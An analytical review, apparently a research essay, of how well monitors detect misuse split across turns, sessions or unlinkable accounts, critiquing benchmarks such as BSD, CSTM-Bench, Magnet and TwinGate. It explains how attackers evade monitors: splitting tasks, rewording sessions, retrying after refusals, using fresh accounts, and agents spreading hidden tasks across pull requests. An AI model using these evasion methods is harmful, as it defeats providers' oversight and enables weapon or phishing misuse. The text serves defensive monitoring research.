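Even the full test has only 525 honest conversations, so a single false alarm gives a false-alarm rate of 0.19%. The benchmark is therefore too small to show whether any of its monitors could detect distributed attacks at the 0.1% rate to which Cunningham and colleagues tuned their classifier.

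### Could the high scores be artefacts?

A detector of harmful conversations can also score well by picking up something unrelated to harm. For example, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four language models and tried to predict which would succeed. They represented each message's content as a list of numbers, so each conversation became a path through a mathematical space. Simple classifiers using measurements of the path, such as its length and speed, had an AUC of 0.991.

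Nearly all of this came from how the attacks ended. The software stopped an attack as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, but let every failed attack run to the limit of eight turns. Leaving out the number of turns made no difference, because a longer conversation also has a longer path. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

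They estimate that length accounted for 95% of the original separation between successes and failures. The calculation assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve. The distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, is then:

*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.991 gives a *d* of 3.35, and an AUC of 0.70 gives 0.74. If length and the other measurements contribute independently, their squared *d* values add, so everything except length contributes 0.74² ÷ 3.35², or about 5% of the total.

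This probably exaggerates the role of length, because the two samples contain different attacks. The six-turn comparison keeps all the failures but only about 12% of the successes, since most of those ended sooner. Attacks that succeed slowly may resemble failures more than quick successes do, which would lower the AUC even if length had no effect.

The experiment also contains only attack conversations, so a perfect attack detector would give them all the same high score and have an AUC of 0.5. Ozmen and Majumdar report that Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.57 on the six-turn conversations and 0.49 when it read only the first four turns, and they take this as a weakness of filters that judge content. But we can learn little from these scores about whether Llama Guard can tell attacks from honest use.

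Differences in length can still distort any test of whole conversations, and Hu and Wang found the same problem in records of AI agents at work. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, undiluted attacks average 30 messages and honest conversations average 28, so length can't explain much of the 0.95 AUC that the monitor judging the agent's latest action achieves on those attacks.

On a sample of 50 attacks and matched honest conversations from the benchmark, the overall-purpose monitor already had an AUC of 0.885 after eight messages, which usually cover only two of the user's requests. This result is harder to interpret. Gemma 4 knew the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's replies, so it may have left hints that raised the AUC. When Pramod and colleagues had it write the replies again without knowing the goal, the AUC barely changed, at 0.881. Most of the monitor's first flags fell on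 the user's messages, which were identical in both versions.

So the early signal comes mainly from the requests in DecomposedHarm. Many attacks may include a suspicious request near the beginning, or the harmful and honest requests may differ in subject or style. Some requests are certainly poorly disguised. In the phishing example, the user asks the agent to send the results to an email address containing the word "hacker". An AUC of 0.95 on such attacks is a realistic estimate for careless attackers but probably too optimistic for careful ones.

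Evidence from inside a language model suggests that conversation history helps detect misuse. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measured how well a model's internal activations separate harmful conversations from harmless ones during attacks such as Crescendo. The separation grew in later turns and was clearest when the model had processed the full conversation. Removing the earlier turns or compressing the conversation into a single message generally weakened it. Later turns in these attacks may be more openly harmful, which would explain why the separation grows but not why it weakens without the earlier turns. A distributed attack may have no openly harmful turn, so its history could help less.

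### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Pramod and colleagues also tried to hide their attacks from the monitor by having Gemma 4 rewrite the agent's explanations of its actions, with up to five attempts per attack and feedback after each failure. This worked on only 1 of 40 distributed attacks against the monitor that judges the agent's latest action. The test was restrictive, though, because it left the user's requests and the agent's tool calls unchanged, and a real attacker could change both.

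Attacks designed to avoid detection are much more successful. For *SLEIGHT-Bench*, Najt, Toft and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 records of AI agents misbehaving in ways that are hard to spot. According to Pramod and colleagues, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 failed to catch 20 of the 40 even once in ten trials, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The agent is the attacker in these records, so it can choose actions that look innocent, whereas a user who splits up a task has less control over what the agent does.

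In *Distributed Attacks in Persistent-State AI Control*, Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) studied a closer parallel, in which an agent spread a hidden task across several pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). According to Pramod and colleagues, showing monitors more of the history was not enough to stop the attacks. The monitor that caught them kept a running record of suspicious steps and tracked how they built up.

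## How much does reading a user's whole history recover?

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can miss a distributed attack if the user opens a new chat for each fragment. A monitor that reads the user's whole history could catch the attack by adding up many slightly suspicious requests, or by detecting that certain requests fit together, as A and B did in the earlier example. The first method works only if the fragments carry at least a weak signal. The second can work even when every fragment is ordinary, but the monitor needs a way to identify which combinations matter. Both methods depend on linking the requests to one user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* points out that whole-history monitors have done well in tests where they had access to the same history from which the attacker combined the answers.

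### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose, as in the *PsychoPass* calculation, that the scores of fragments and of honest requests follow bell curves of equal width. A gap of *d* standard deviations between their averages then gives an AUC of Φ(*d*/√2), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Now compare the total score of a user who sent *n* fragments with the total for an honest user who sent *n* requests. The average gap between the totals is *n* times as large as the gap between single prompts. If the scores are independent, the random spread grows only by a factor of √*n*, because high and low scores partly cancel out. This gives:

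AUC over *n* prompts = Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(AUC of one prompt))

Llama Guard's AUC on single BSD fragments was 0.60, and Φ⁻¹(0.60) is 0.253. For twelve fragments, √12 × 0.253 is 0.878, and Φ(0.878) gives a calculated AUC of 0.81.

Harmless requests increase the random spread of the total score but not the gap. If a history of *n* requests contains *k* fragments, the multiplier is *k*/√*n* instead of √*n*. Mixing the same twelve fragments with 108 harmless requests lowers the multiplier from 3.46 to 1.10, and the AUC falls to 0.61, barely above the AUC for a single fragment.

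The table shows how the AUC depends on the strength of the single-prompt classifier and the amount of harmless traffic. Each column compares the attacker with an honest user who sent the same number of requests.

| AUC on one prompt | 12 fragments alone | 12 fragments among 120 requests | 12 fragments among 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
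| 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

In the top row, the fragments have no signal of their own, so adding up their scores achieves nothing.

The calculation is optimistic because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. A microbiology student may send dozens of requests that all score fairly high, and those errors don't cancel out. If each pair of a user's scores has a correlation of just 0.1, twelve fragments with a single-prompt AUC of 0.60 reach a combined AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.81, and no number of fragments could raise it above 0.79.

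### Choosing which requests to keep

Summing treats every request alike, but a monitor can also discard the requests that look harmless and examine the rest more closely. Brown and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which requests to examine. They trace the general idea to computer vision, where some defences compare each new image with earlier ones to detect someone probing a classifier.

Their simpler method is a rolling window, in which a classifier reads the user's most recent requests. They assume the window holds about 30 requests of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The method works well when half of the recent requests are fragments. It fails when enough harmless requests arrive between fragments to push the earlier fragments out of the window.

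Their other method keeps a buffer of up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. The version of Llama Guard that Brown and colleagues had trained on BSD fragments scores each request when it arrives. At each new request, a second model reads the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign. If the user is labeled harmful, the provider refuses their later requests. The buffer needs little storage and only one extra model call per request.

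We can estimate how much the buffer helps by assuming normally distributed scores and the trained classifier's AUC of 0.76. If 40 of a user's 400 requests are fragments spread evenly over time, a window of 30 contains three fragments on average, while the buffer contains about eleven. If only four of the 400 are fragments, the window contains 0.3 on average and the buffer 1.3. The buffer contains about four times as many fragments as the window in both cases, but in the second case its other 28 or 29 entries are the user's most suspicious-looking harmless requests.

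The buffer therefore depends on the single-turn classifier that fills it. Brown and colleagues assume that fragments look more harmful, on average, than the requests around them. For fragments like those in DecompBench, which guard models almost never flagged, the classifier's scores might be so uninformative that the buffer would do no better than a random sample.

### What the buffer gained

To test the buffer, Brown and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. Benign users made only harmless requests, while each request from a harmful user had a set chance of being a fragment. They compared the trained Llama-Guard-3-8B with Llama-3-70B, a larger general model from Meta, for reading the buffer.

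| Model | AUC on single prompts | AUC on users, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on BSD fragments | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The trained guard model gained almost nothing from the buffer. By the formula, adding up its scores on twelve undiluted fragments would give an AUC of 0.99, so dilution, correlated scores or difficulty in judging a list must have greatly reduced its performance. Llama-3-70B was worse on single prompts but much better at judging a collection of them, an advantage Brown and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to learn from the text it is given. Some of its improvement may have come from the guard model, which chose the prompts Llama read.

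The simulation appears to draw each request separately, so a harmful user's fragments may come from different questions. If so, the test measures how well a monitor recognises a user who makes many suspicious requests. It is weaker evidence of whether a monitor can work out that six particular requests would together help someone build one weapon.

Brown and colleagues also report precision when recall is 90%, for increasingly diluted histories. They conclude that the buffer "dramatically outperforms" judging single prompts.

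| Share of a harmful user's requests that are fragments | Precision, single prompts | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

This comparison is less favourable to the buffer than it looks, because the middle column counts prompts and the right-hand column counts users. Making fragments rarer lowers precision on prompts even if the classifier works as well as before, but it doesn't make harmful users any rarer.

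The bottom row suggests that the buffer's steady precision has little to do with detection. If these histories also contained at most 400 requests, a fragment rate of 1 in 4,000 would leave more than 90% of the "harmful" users with no fragments. A monitor could not distinguish those users from benign ones, so it could reach 90% recall only by flagging nearly everybody. Its precision would then be close to the share of harmful users in the test, which must have been about 17%. With that share, the 18.7% in the top row would mean flagging around 80% of benign users. The "false positive rate" that the appendix lists for each row is the share of flags that are wrong (one minus the precision), not the share of benign users flagged.

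These results are for a very high recall, and a provider willing to catch fewer attackers would have fewer false positives. Even so, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that dilution can significantly raise false positives for every classifier they tried.

### Reading everything or reading a selection

Brown and colleagues needed the buffer partly because their classifiers could accept only short texts. Many current models can process a million tokens, enough for a long history. In Azarafrooz's benchmark, CSTM-Bench, rewording hid many attacks from a judge that saw one session at a time. The benchmark also tests whether a judge that sees the whole history can catch them.

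Each attack in CSTM-Bench is part of a series of 22 to 40 sessions with an AI agent, such as a customer-support assistant, that has a written policy on what it may do. Azarafrooz tested the session judge, the monitor that reads the whole history, and a third monitor that reads only selected parts of it. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To select messages, a program first converts a set of policy-compliant example sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It measures how far each new message is from these examples and discards messages that are close to them. It keeps at most 50 entries, merging the most similar ones if there are more. Claude then reads the original text of the kept messages, starting with the most unusual.

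The table shows the number of attacks flagged before and after the rewording, along with false alarms on ordinary work and on harmless work designed to resemble an attack.

| Monitor | Original attacks flagged (of 26) | Reworded attacks flagged (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms, attack-like work (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
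| Whole history | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The selection gave the best results on the reworded attacks and the fewest false alarms. Reading the whole history caught slightly fewer attacks than judging each session separately, but it raised fewer false alarms, especially on ordinary work.

The twelve reworded attacks that passed the session judge are the best test of what a history adds, because the judge could not detect them from any single session. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* says in its text that the rewording got fourteen attacks past the judge, but its results show twelve. The monitor with the whole history caught five of the twelve, and the monitor with selected messages caught six. Reading across sessions therefore recovered about half of these attacks, and selecting messages made almost no difference. In the five that the whole-history monitor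 caught, concrete traces such as tool calls or user identifiers still formed a pattern across several sessions.

Selecting messages helped mainly on the other fourteen attacks, which still contained at least one session that the judge could recognise. The monitor caught thirteen of these when given selected messages, but only eight when given the whole history. Azarafrooz attributes the whole-history monitor's six misses to dilution. A provider could flag an attack whenever either the session judge or the whole-history monitor did. This would catch 19 of the 26 reworded attacks, but it would also produce all of the session judge's false alarms.

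Azarafrooz attributes the better results to the limited size of the selection, which forces out harmless material. But no attack in the published breakdown has more than 40 messages, so the 50-message limit never took effect. The improvement could instead have come from the filter that discards policy-compliant messages, the order of the remaining messages, or the instructions, which Azarafrooz rewrote for the monitor that reads the selected messages. Testing the whole history with equivalent instructions would help separate these explanations. The experiment also didn't test the method on a history of thousands of messages, where the limit would matter.

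The samples are also small. On the reworded attacks, the monitor reading the selection caught seven that the monitor reading the whole history missed, and the reverse happened once. If the two monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Zero false alarms in 14 ordinary scenarios is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 20%.

Keeping a selection also requires extra computation, which the detection results don't include. A provider can reuse a model's earlier computations only for the part of the input before the first change. Each unusual new message can reorder the selection, and on average only about 44% of it stayed in place at the front from one check to the next.

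### Counting what the user has obtained

The monitors in BSD and CSTM-Bench mostly judge what users ask. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) argues that a monitor should instead track what users have obtained. Users can easily give a false reason for a request, and the rewording in CSTM-Bench worked largely by presenting each session as authorised work. Changing the model's output is harder, because the attacker needs that output.

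Magnet starts from a list of harmful projects that experts have broken down into components. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain. A component counts as obtained if it appears in any of the user's sessions. Magnet flags the user once the obtained components cover a chosen fraction of any project on the list.

For the surprise party, the list might contain a playlist, a cake recipe, an invitation and a room. A session about songs gives 1000 and a later one about cake gives 0100, so the inventory becomes 1100. Fifty sessions about tax returns would leave it unchanged, as would asking for the same recipe again. This method fits requests together and can work even if each component is innocent, but somebody planning a school reunion would end up with the same inventory.

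### Does splitting across sessions help the attacker?

Isak and Dressman first measured how much attackers gain from using separate sessions. They gave nine models two harmful tasks, one involving phishing and the other an improvised weapon, and packaged the same subtasks in three ways. They ran each combination of model, task and packaging 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all. A run counted as a success if its results met at least half the items on a checklist.

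| Packaging | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All subtasks in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One subtask per turn, in one conversation | 26% |
| One subtask per session | 37.4% |

Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the subtasks were in separate sessions. This supports the explanation that models refuse less when the other requests aren't in their context.

The models differed widely, which the average does not show. Splitting did not meaningfully help with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. It can't have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol either, because that model's checklist results are too low for any run to have succeeded. The model satisfied none of the six items for the weapon task and only two of the eight for phishing, both about the absence of "demo" labels. Two tasks are too few to rank the models, as Isak and Dressman say, and the success rates would change with a different pass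 mark.

### How Magnet compares with other detectors

Isak and Dressman then tested Magnet on 336 scenarios against two other detectors. One judges each session separately. The other, modelled on CSTM-Bench, selects the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of harmful components and gives one verdict on all of them. All three use Gemini 3.5 Flash and the same expert list.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
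|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression (20 selected messages) | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% |

The paper doesn't report Magnet's precision, but it follows from recall and F1. Looking across sessions at all raises recall by 27 to 30 percentage points. The gap between Magnet and compression is much smaller. If half the scenarios were attacks, it would be five more attacks caught and one fewer false alarm.

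The paper is inconsistent about whether benign sessions weaken the compression detector. According to its introduction, the detector becomes less able to distinguish attacks when benign sessions dilute them. But its results section, which covers an experiment that added benign sessions to the attacks, describes all the approaches as "relatively invariant to benign noise dilution". The experiment is better evidence than the introduction, and it gives no reason to prefer Magnet for diluted histories.

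A second experiment supports Magnet more clearly. Isak and Dressman repeated one session of an attack many times in the history, and the copies can fill the compression detector's 20 places.

| Copies of the repeated session | Recall, compression | Recall, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Compression works until there are 20 copies and then fails abruptly. A provider could probably fix this by removing near-duplicates before choosing the messages, and the selection method in CSTM-Bench already merges similar entries when it is full. The baseline in this test is therefore weaker than the method it represents.

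Magnet's column shows how noisy these figures are. Repeating a session adds nothing new to a union, so Magnet's recall should stay constant, but it varies between 62% and 73%. This variation, which presumably comes from the sampling of attacks or from inconsistent marking by the language model, is larger than Magnet's three-point lead over compression in the main test.

### Projects nobody listed, and honest users who match the list

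Magnet can detect only the projects experts have put on its list. Isak and Dressman compare this to antivirus signatures, which identify known threats well but do not generalise to new ones. Both attacks in their test were on the list, so the 75% recall is for attacks the experts had anticipated. An attack with a different structure could leave Magnet's inventory empty. The other two detectors used the same list, so the test can't show whether they would have performed better without it.

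The labels may favour Magnet too. A scenario counts as an attack if the user obtained enough of the harmful components, which is close to what Magnet measures. The benign scenarios were ordinary WildChat conversations and failed attacks. Flagging a failed attack therefore counts as a false positive, although a provider might want to know about the attack.

Neither kind of benign scenario adequately represents honest users who need the same components for their work. A web developer may produce login pages, email templates and hosting instructions over a year. Because Magnet's inventory never shrinks, the risk to such users grows with time. Suppose a project has four components, and each of the developer's sessions has a 1% chance of producing each component, independently of the others. The chance that the inventory contains all four is below 0.01% after 10 sessions, but 16% after 100 and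 82% after 300.

Isak and Dressman added benign sessions only to attacks, so their experiment doesn't measure this effect. Deleting components after a few months would protect long-standing users, but it would also let a patient attacker go unnoticed. A better list could include components that honest users rarely need, though many projects may not have such components.

### One attacker among 10,000 users

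A precision of 95% may not be good enough to act on, because precision depends on how many of the scenarios were attacks. Isak and Dressman describe their set as balanced. If that means 168 attacks and 168 benign scenarios, we can calculate the number of flags from the published recall and precision. The results are all within rounding of whole numbers, which suggests the assumption is right.

Magnet flagged 126 attacks, a recall of 75%. It also raised six false alarms, so 126 of its 132 flags were correct, a precision of 95.5%. Its false-positive rate was 6 out of 168, or 3.6%.

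If one user in 10,000 were an attacker, Magnet would flag that attacker 75% of the time and would also flag 3.6% of the other 9,999 users, or about 357 people. Its precision would be 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 357), or about 0.2%.

| Detector | Attacks flagged (of 168) | Benign scenarios flagged (of 168) | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision with 1 attacker in 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
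| Each session separately | 75 | 3 | 1.8% | 96.2% | 0.25% |
| Compression | 121 | 7 | 4.2% | 94.5% | 0.17% |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 3.6% | 95.5% | 0.21% |

For all three detectors, more than 99% of flagged users would be false positives, and the detector with the lowest recall would have the highest precision. Automatically blocking every flagged user would be unacceptable on a general service.

For half of Magnet's flags to be correct at this base rate, it could flag only about one honest user in 13,000. A test with 168 benign scenarios is far too small to establish a false-positive rate that low.

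Pramod and colleagues assume that a provider's staff can review only a fixed number of false alarms. On a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, Magnet would flag 75 attackers and about 35,700 honest users. If the staff could review 1,000 of those accounts and chose them at random, they would expect to find two attackers. They could do better by starting with the users who have the most complete inventories.

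A second automated check could also narrow the list. If it cleared 99% of the honest users whom Magnet flags and kept 90% of the attackers, precision would rise from 0.2% to about 16%, which is high enough for a review team to use. A real second check would probably clear fewer of the honest users, because the ones Magnet flags are those whose histories look most like an attack.

Brown and colleagues' monitor checks the user again at every new request, which would add more false alarms. A test that checks each simulated user only once does not count them.

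## What if the requests come from accounts that cannot be linked?

A monitor that reads one user's history can't connect the fragments of an attack if each comes from a different account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which Bowen Sun and four colleagues posted in August 2026, studies this case. Its main result is that if honest users ask for the same things in the same way, a provider can't stop such attacks without also refusing those users. The result depends on several assumptions, some of which don't always hold in practice.

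### Who asks and who receives the answers

Sun's team groups requests in two ways. The provider sees "linkable groups", which are sets of requests it can connect, for instance because they share an account or an internet address. The harm depends on "access coalitions", which are parties that can each collect all the answers they receive in one place.

In the surprise-party example, an organiser who uses four accounts counts as four linkable groups but one coalition. The reverse happens when colleagues share an office account but not the answers they get. A monitor that adds up requests by account would miss the organiser. Adding them up across the whole service would catch the organiser, but it would also treat an unrelated disc jockey, baker and restaurant guest as one person planning a party.

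### Two explanations for the same traffic

Suppose four new accounts each ask one of the party questions. In one world, they all belong to the organiser. In another, they belong to four strangers who never exchange answers. The wording, timing, order and account details are identical in both. The proof that no monitor can tell these worlds apart has three steps:

1. Fix the monitor's rule and any random numbers it uses. The first request is the same in both worlds, so the monitor makes the same decision.
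2. The history is then also the same, so the monitor makes the same decision on the second request, and so on to the last.
3. If the monitor allows all four requests, the organiser has a complete plan in the first world, but nobody has one in the second.

The monitor could refuse one of the requests as a precaution, but in the second world it would be refusing an innocent user. Reading the model's answers, its internal activations or another classifier's scores doesn't help either. The provider computes all of these from the same traffic, so they are the same in both worlds.

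However, two worlds can produce the same traffic without being equally likely. If four new accounts request the four parts of a known harmful task within an hour, one attacker may be a much better explanation than four strangers, and a monitor could act on those odds. Sun's team rules this out with a stronger assumption, "role exchangeability", which means that, given everything the provider can see, the attacker's request for a given part is equally likely to be any of the requests for that part. The numerical limits on defences depend on this assumption, not on the two-worlds argument alone.

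### Honest regulars and honest strangers

Role exchangeability can fail if honest users are recognisable. The team used a dataset of 91 tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests to work out two extreme cases for an attacker who requests each part once.

In the favourable case, all the honest requests for a given part of a task come from one stable group, like a bakery that asks for large-cake recipes every week, while the attacker uses new accounts. The provider picks one necessary part of each task and refuses the first request for it from any group it hasn't seen before. This stops every attack and refuses one honest request per task, or 91 of 11,393 (0.8%).

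In the unfavourable case, honest users also arrive as strangers, so being new no longer distinguishes the attacker. To stop every attack, the provider has to refuse everyone who asks for at least one part of each task. Even if it always picks the part with the fewest honest requests, it refuses 1,998 of the 11,393, or 17.5%. A smaller budget buys proportionally less protection:

attack success = 1 − (share of honest requests refused ÷ share refused when stopping every attack)

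With a limit of 1%, attack success is 1 − 1 ÷ 17.5, or about 94%.

Real services probably fall somewhere between these cases. When the researchers assigned honest users to groups at random and refused newcomers within the 1% limit, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. These groupings are hypothetical because public data don't show who shares answers with whom.

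### What retries do to a 1% limit

Suppose a task has four parts and the provider refuses 1% of requests for each part, independently and at random. An attacker who tries each part once gets all four with probability 0.99⁴, or 96%. With one retry per part, the attacker misses a part only if the provider refuses it twice, which happens with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. The chance of getting all four is then 0.9999⁴, or 99.96%.

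A provider can do better by refusing consistently. Suppose equal numbers of honest users want each of the four parts. Before each attack, there is a 4% chance that the provider activates a rule against one part. While the rule is active, the provider refuses every request for that part, including retries. It therefore refuses 1% of honest requests overall (a quarter of them, 4% of the time), and 96% of attacks succeed.

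The effect of retries on this rule depends on how we measure the burden on honest users, who also try again after a refusal. The provider has to use the rule less often to stay within its limit if we count every refusal, but not if we count only the honest users who never get an answer.

| Attempts allowed per part | Independent refusals | Consistent refusals, counting every refusal | Consistent refusals, counting each honest user once |
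|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 99.2% | 96.0% |

The team concludes that no useful defence survives retries, but its formula for the last column contains no penalty for retries. That column is optimistic in a different way, because the formula assumes the provider makes one random choice for the whole attack. A real provider doesn't know when an attack begins, and an attacker who waits long enough may find the rule inactive.

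Attackers can also learn from refusals which requests get through. In the team's simulations, attackers who adapted this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who didn't. The provider has no equivalent feedback, because it never finds out whether a refused request came from an attacker.

### Looking for fragments in anonymous traffic

Researchers have nevertheless reported good results with some detectors that don't use account information. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Sun helped build before the study of unlinkable identities. It uses an encoder to turn each request into an embedding. An ordinary encoder would put party songs and cake recipes far apart because they are about different subjects. TwinGate's developers train theirs to put fragments of the same harmful task close together and keep harmless requests away from them. The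 training data include the original, undivided task as a common point for its fragments to cluster around.

TwinGate compares each new request with every stored request from all users and blocks it if any is close enough. Before this comparison, a second encoder, without the first one's special training, checks whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one. If so, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision, which keeps popular harmless questions from triggering false alarms.

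In tests on harmful tasks absent from its training data, TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in about 77% of attacks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of honest requests. The first block came at fragment 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically received one or two answers. In a separate test with a live attacking program, the attack success rate fell from about 99% to 9%, and rose only to 18% when the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked.

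TwinGate also handles more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors. At that speed, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would block about 290,000 harmless requests a day. The processor that stores past requests can hold about six million, which is less than an hour of traffic at full speed. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by merging similar entries, and performance held up with storage for only a quarter of the test traffic. A patient attacker could still spread requests over a longer period than the stored history covers, unless the provider bought more storage and kept users' data longer.

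The test's main weakness is its choice of harmless fragments, which came from general instruction datasets. The harmful ones came from safety benchmarks, so the two groups differ in subject as well as purpose. If surprise parties were forbidden, TwinGate would learn to put the songs and the cake recipe close together. Because a single earlier match is enough to trigger a block, it could then block a baker who asked for the recipe because a disc jockey with no connection to the baker had asked for the songs an hour earlier.

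### Clustering transcripts across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues use a language model to check matches before acting on them. Their monitor gives each AI agent's transcript a suspicion score and places it in a cluster of similar transcripts from other accounts. If the transcript is suspicious enough, or if several others in the cluster are, a second model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack. This review is rare, so about 99% of requests have almost no added delay.

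In one test attack, a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided cybersecurity challenges among separate GPT-5.2 agents. The weaker model solved none of the challenges by itself but 37% to 40% with this help. An ordinary monitor that reads one transcript at a time caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

The table compares the two monitors at similar false-positive rates. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests.

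| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One transcript at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One transcript at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering caught roughly ten percentage points more attacks in both cases, but it would still be difficult to use for automatic blocking. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, so most interruptions would be mistakes even if it stopped every harmful one. Misuse is much rarer than this on most services, which would make the share of mistakes even larger.

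The harmless traffic came from coding and web-browsing agents, not from people working on the same security problems. As with TwinGate, the test therefore doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt honest users who make matched requests. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor doesn't solve distributed misuse. It relies on fragments being similar enough to fall in the same cluster, and testers found that changes in vocabulary could separate them. The team then had the monitor search several related clusters at once.

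### Testing defences on matched requests

Sun's team tested adapted versions of both systems on matched benign requests. The team started with 491 synthetic cyber-programming tasks that two commercial models refused. A local model with its refusals removed split each task into parts and sent them separately to a commercial service. The researchers kept only the tasks that the local model couldn't complete alone but could complete with the service's answers. Of the 262 tasks left, 91 had at least ten matched benign requests for every part. Those 91 tasks have 365 parts, which the study calls operations.

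The researchers created the matched requests by having models rewrite each attack request for a harmless setting. They kept a rewrite only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's request. They also rotated which request played the attacker's role, so a defence couldn't succeed by recognising the attacker's wording.

They set thresholds on separate data, aiming to refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. The final tests used 21 of the 91 tasks and another 23 tasks from families that no defence had seen. The table shows attack success with one attempt per part, and the share of matched requests refused. All policies met the limit on ordinary traffic.

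| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched requests refused | Attack success, new families | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian (guard model) | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering with a judge | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
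| Judge with a list of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with a record of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect record of parts released to all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

None of the ten policies, one of which was no defence, stopped attacks within the limits. Retries helped attackers. In an easier version of the test, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to 9% on the first attempt and the matching method held it to 0%, but one retry raised both to about 99%.

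The last row is the strongest evidence that better recognition wouldn't be enough. The policy in that row identifies exactly which part each request asks for, but it has to refuse more than a fifth of matched requests to stop every attack. With a separate record for each account, it refused no honest requests, but every attack from fresh accounts succeeded. A hypothetical monitor with information about who pooled the answers could stop every attack without refusing anyone else.

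The rows for practical defences are weaker evidence. The four judges used a model with only 2 billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched request opened with a long background passage, so in 2,488 of 2,491 cases the judges never reached the question. TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request. The researchers found these problems and rescored the requests without the passage. Most defences' scores still separated relevant requests from ordinary traffic, but not attackers from honest users. A repaired TwinGate still blocked nothing within the limits. However, the attack success rates in the table come from the original, shortened inputs, so they may understate what a stronger judge could do.

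Assigning the attacker's role by rotation also makes the roles exchangeable by design. The experiment therefore measures what happens when roles are exchangeable, but can't show how often they are on a real service.

A provider might also accept a refusal rate above 1% if few honest users needed the parts. In one of the study's traffic mixes, matched requests made up 0.061% of honest traffic. Refusing 25.5% of them would affect about one honest request in 6,400, but all of those refusals would fall on people who need those functions.

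### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption that accounts cannot be linked was wrong in one large real case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They wanted the exchanges for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Like a distributed attack, this depends on pooling answers across accounts, though it is not a distributed attack in the sense used so far. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and request metadata, and in one campaign it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

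This is encouraging, but even the smallest campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges. An attack with seven fragments leaves far fewer traces, and undetected campaigns don't appear in such reports.

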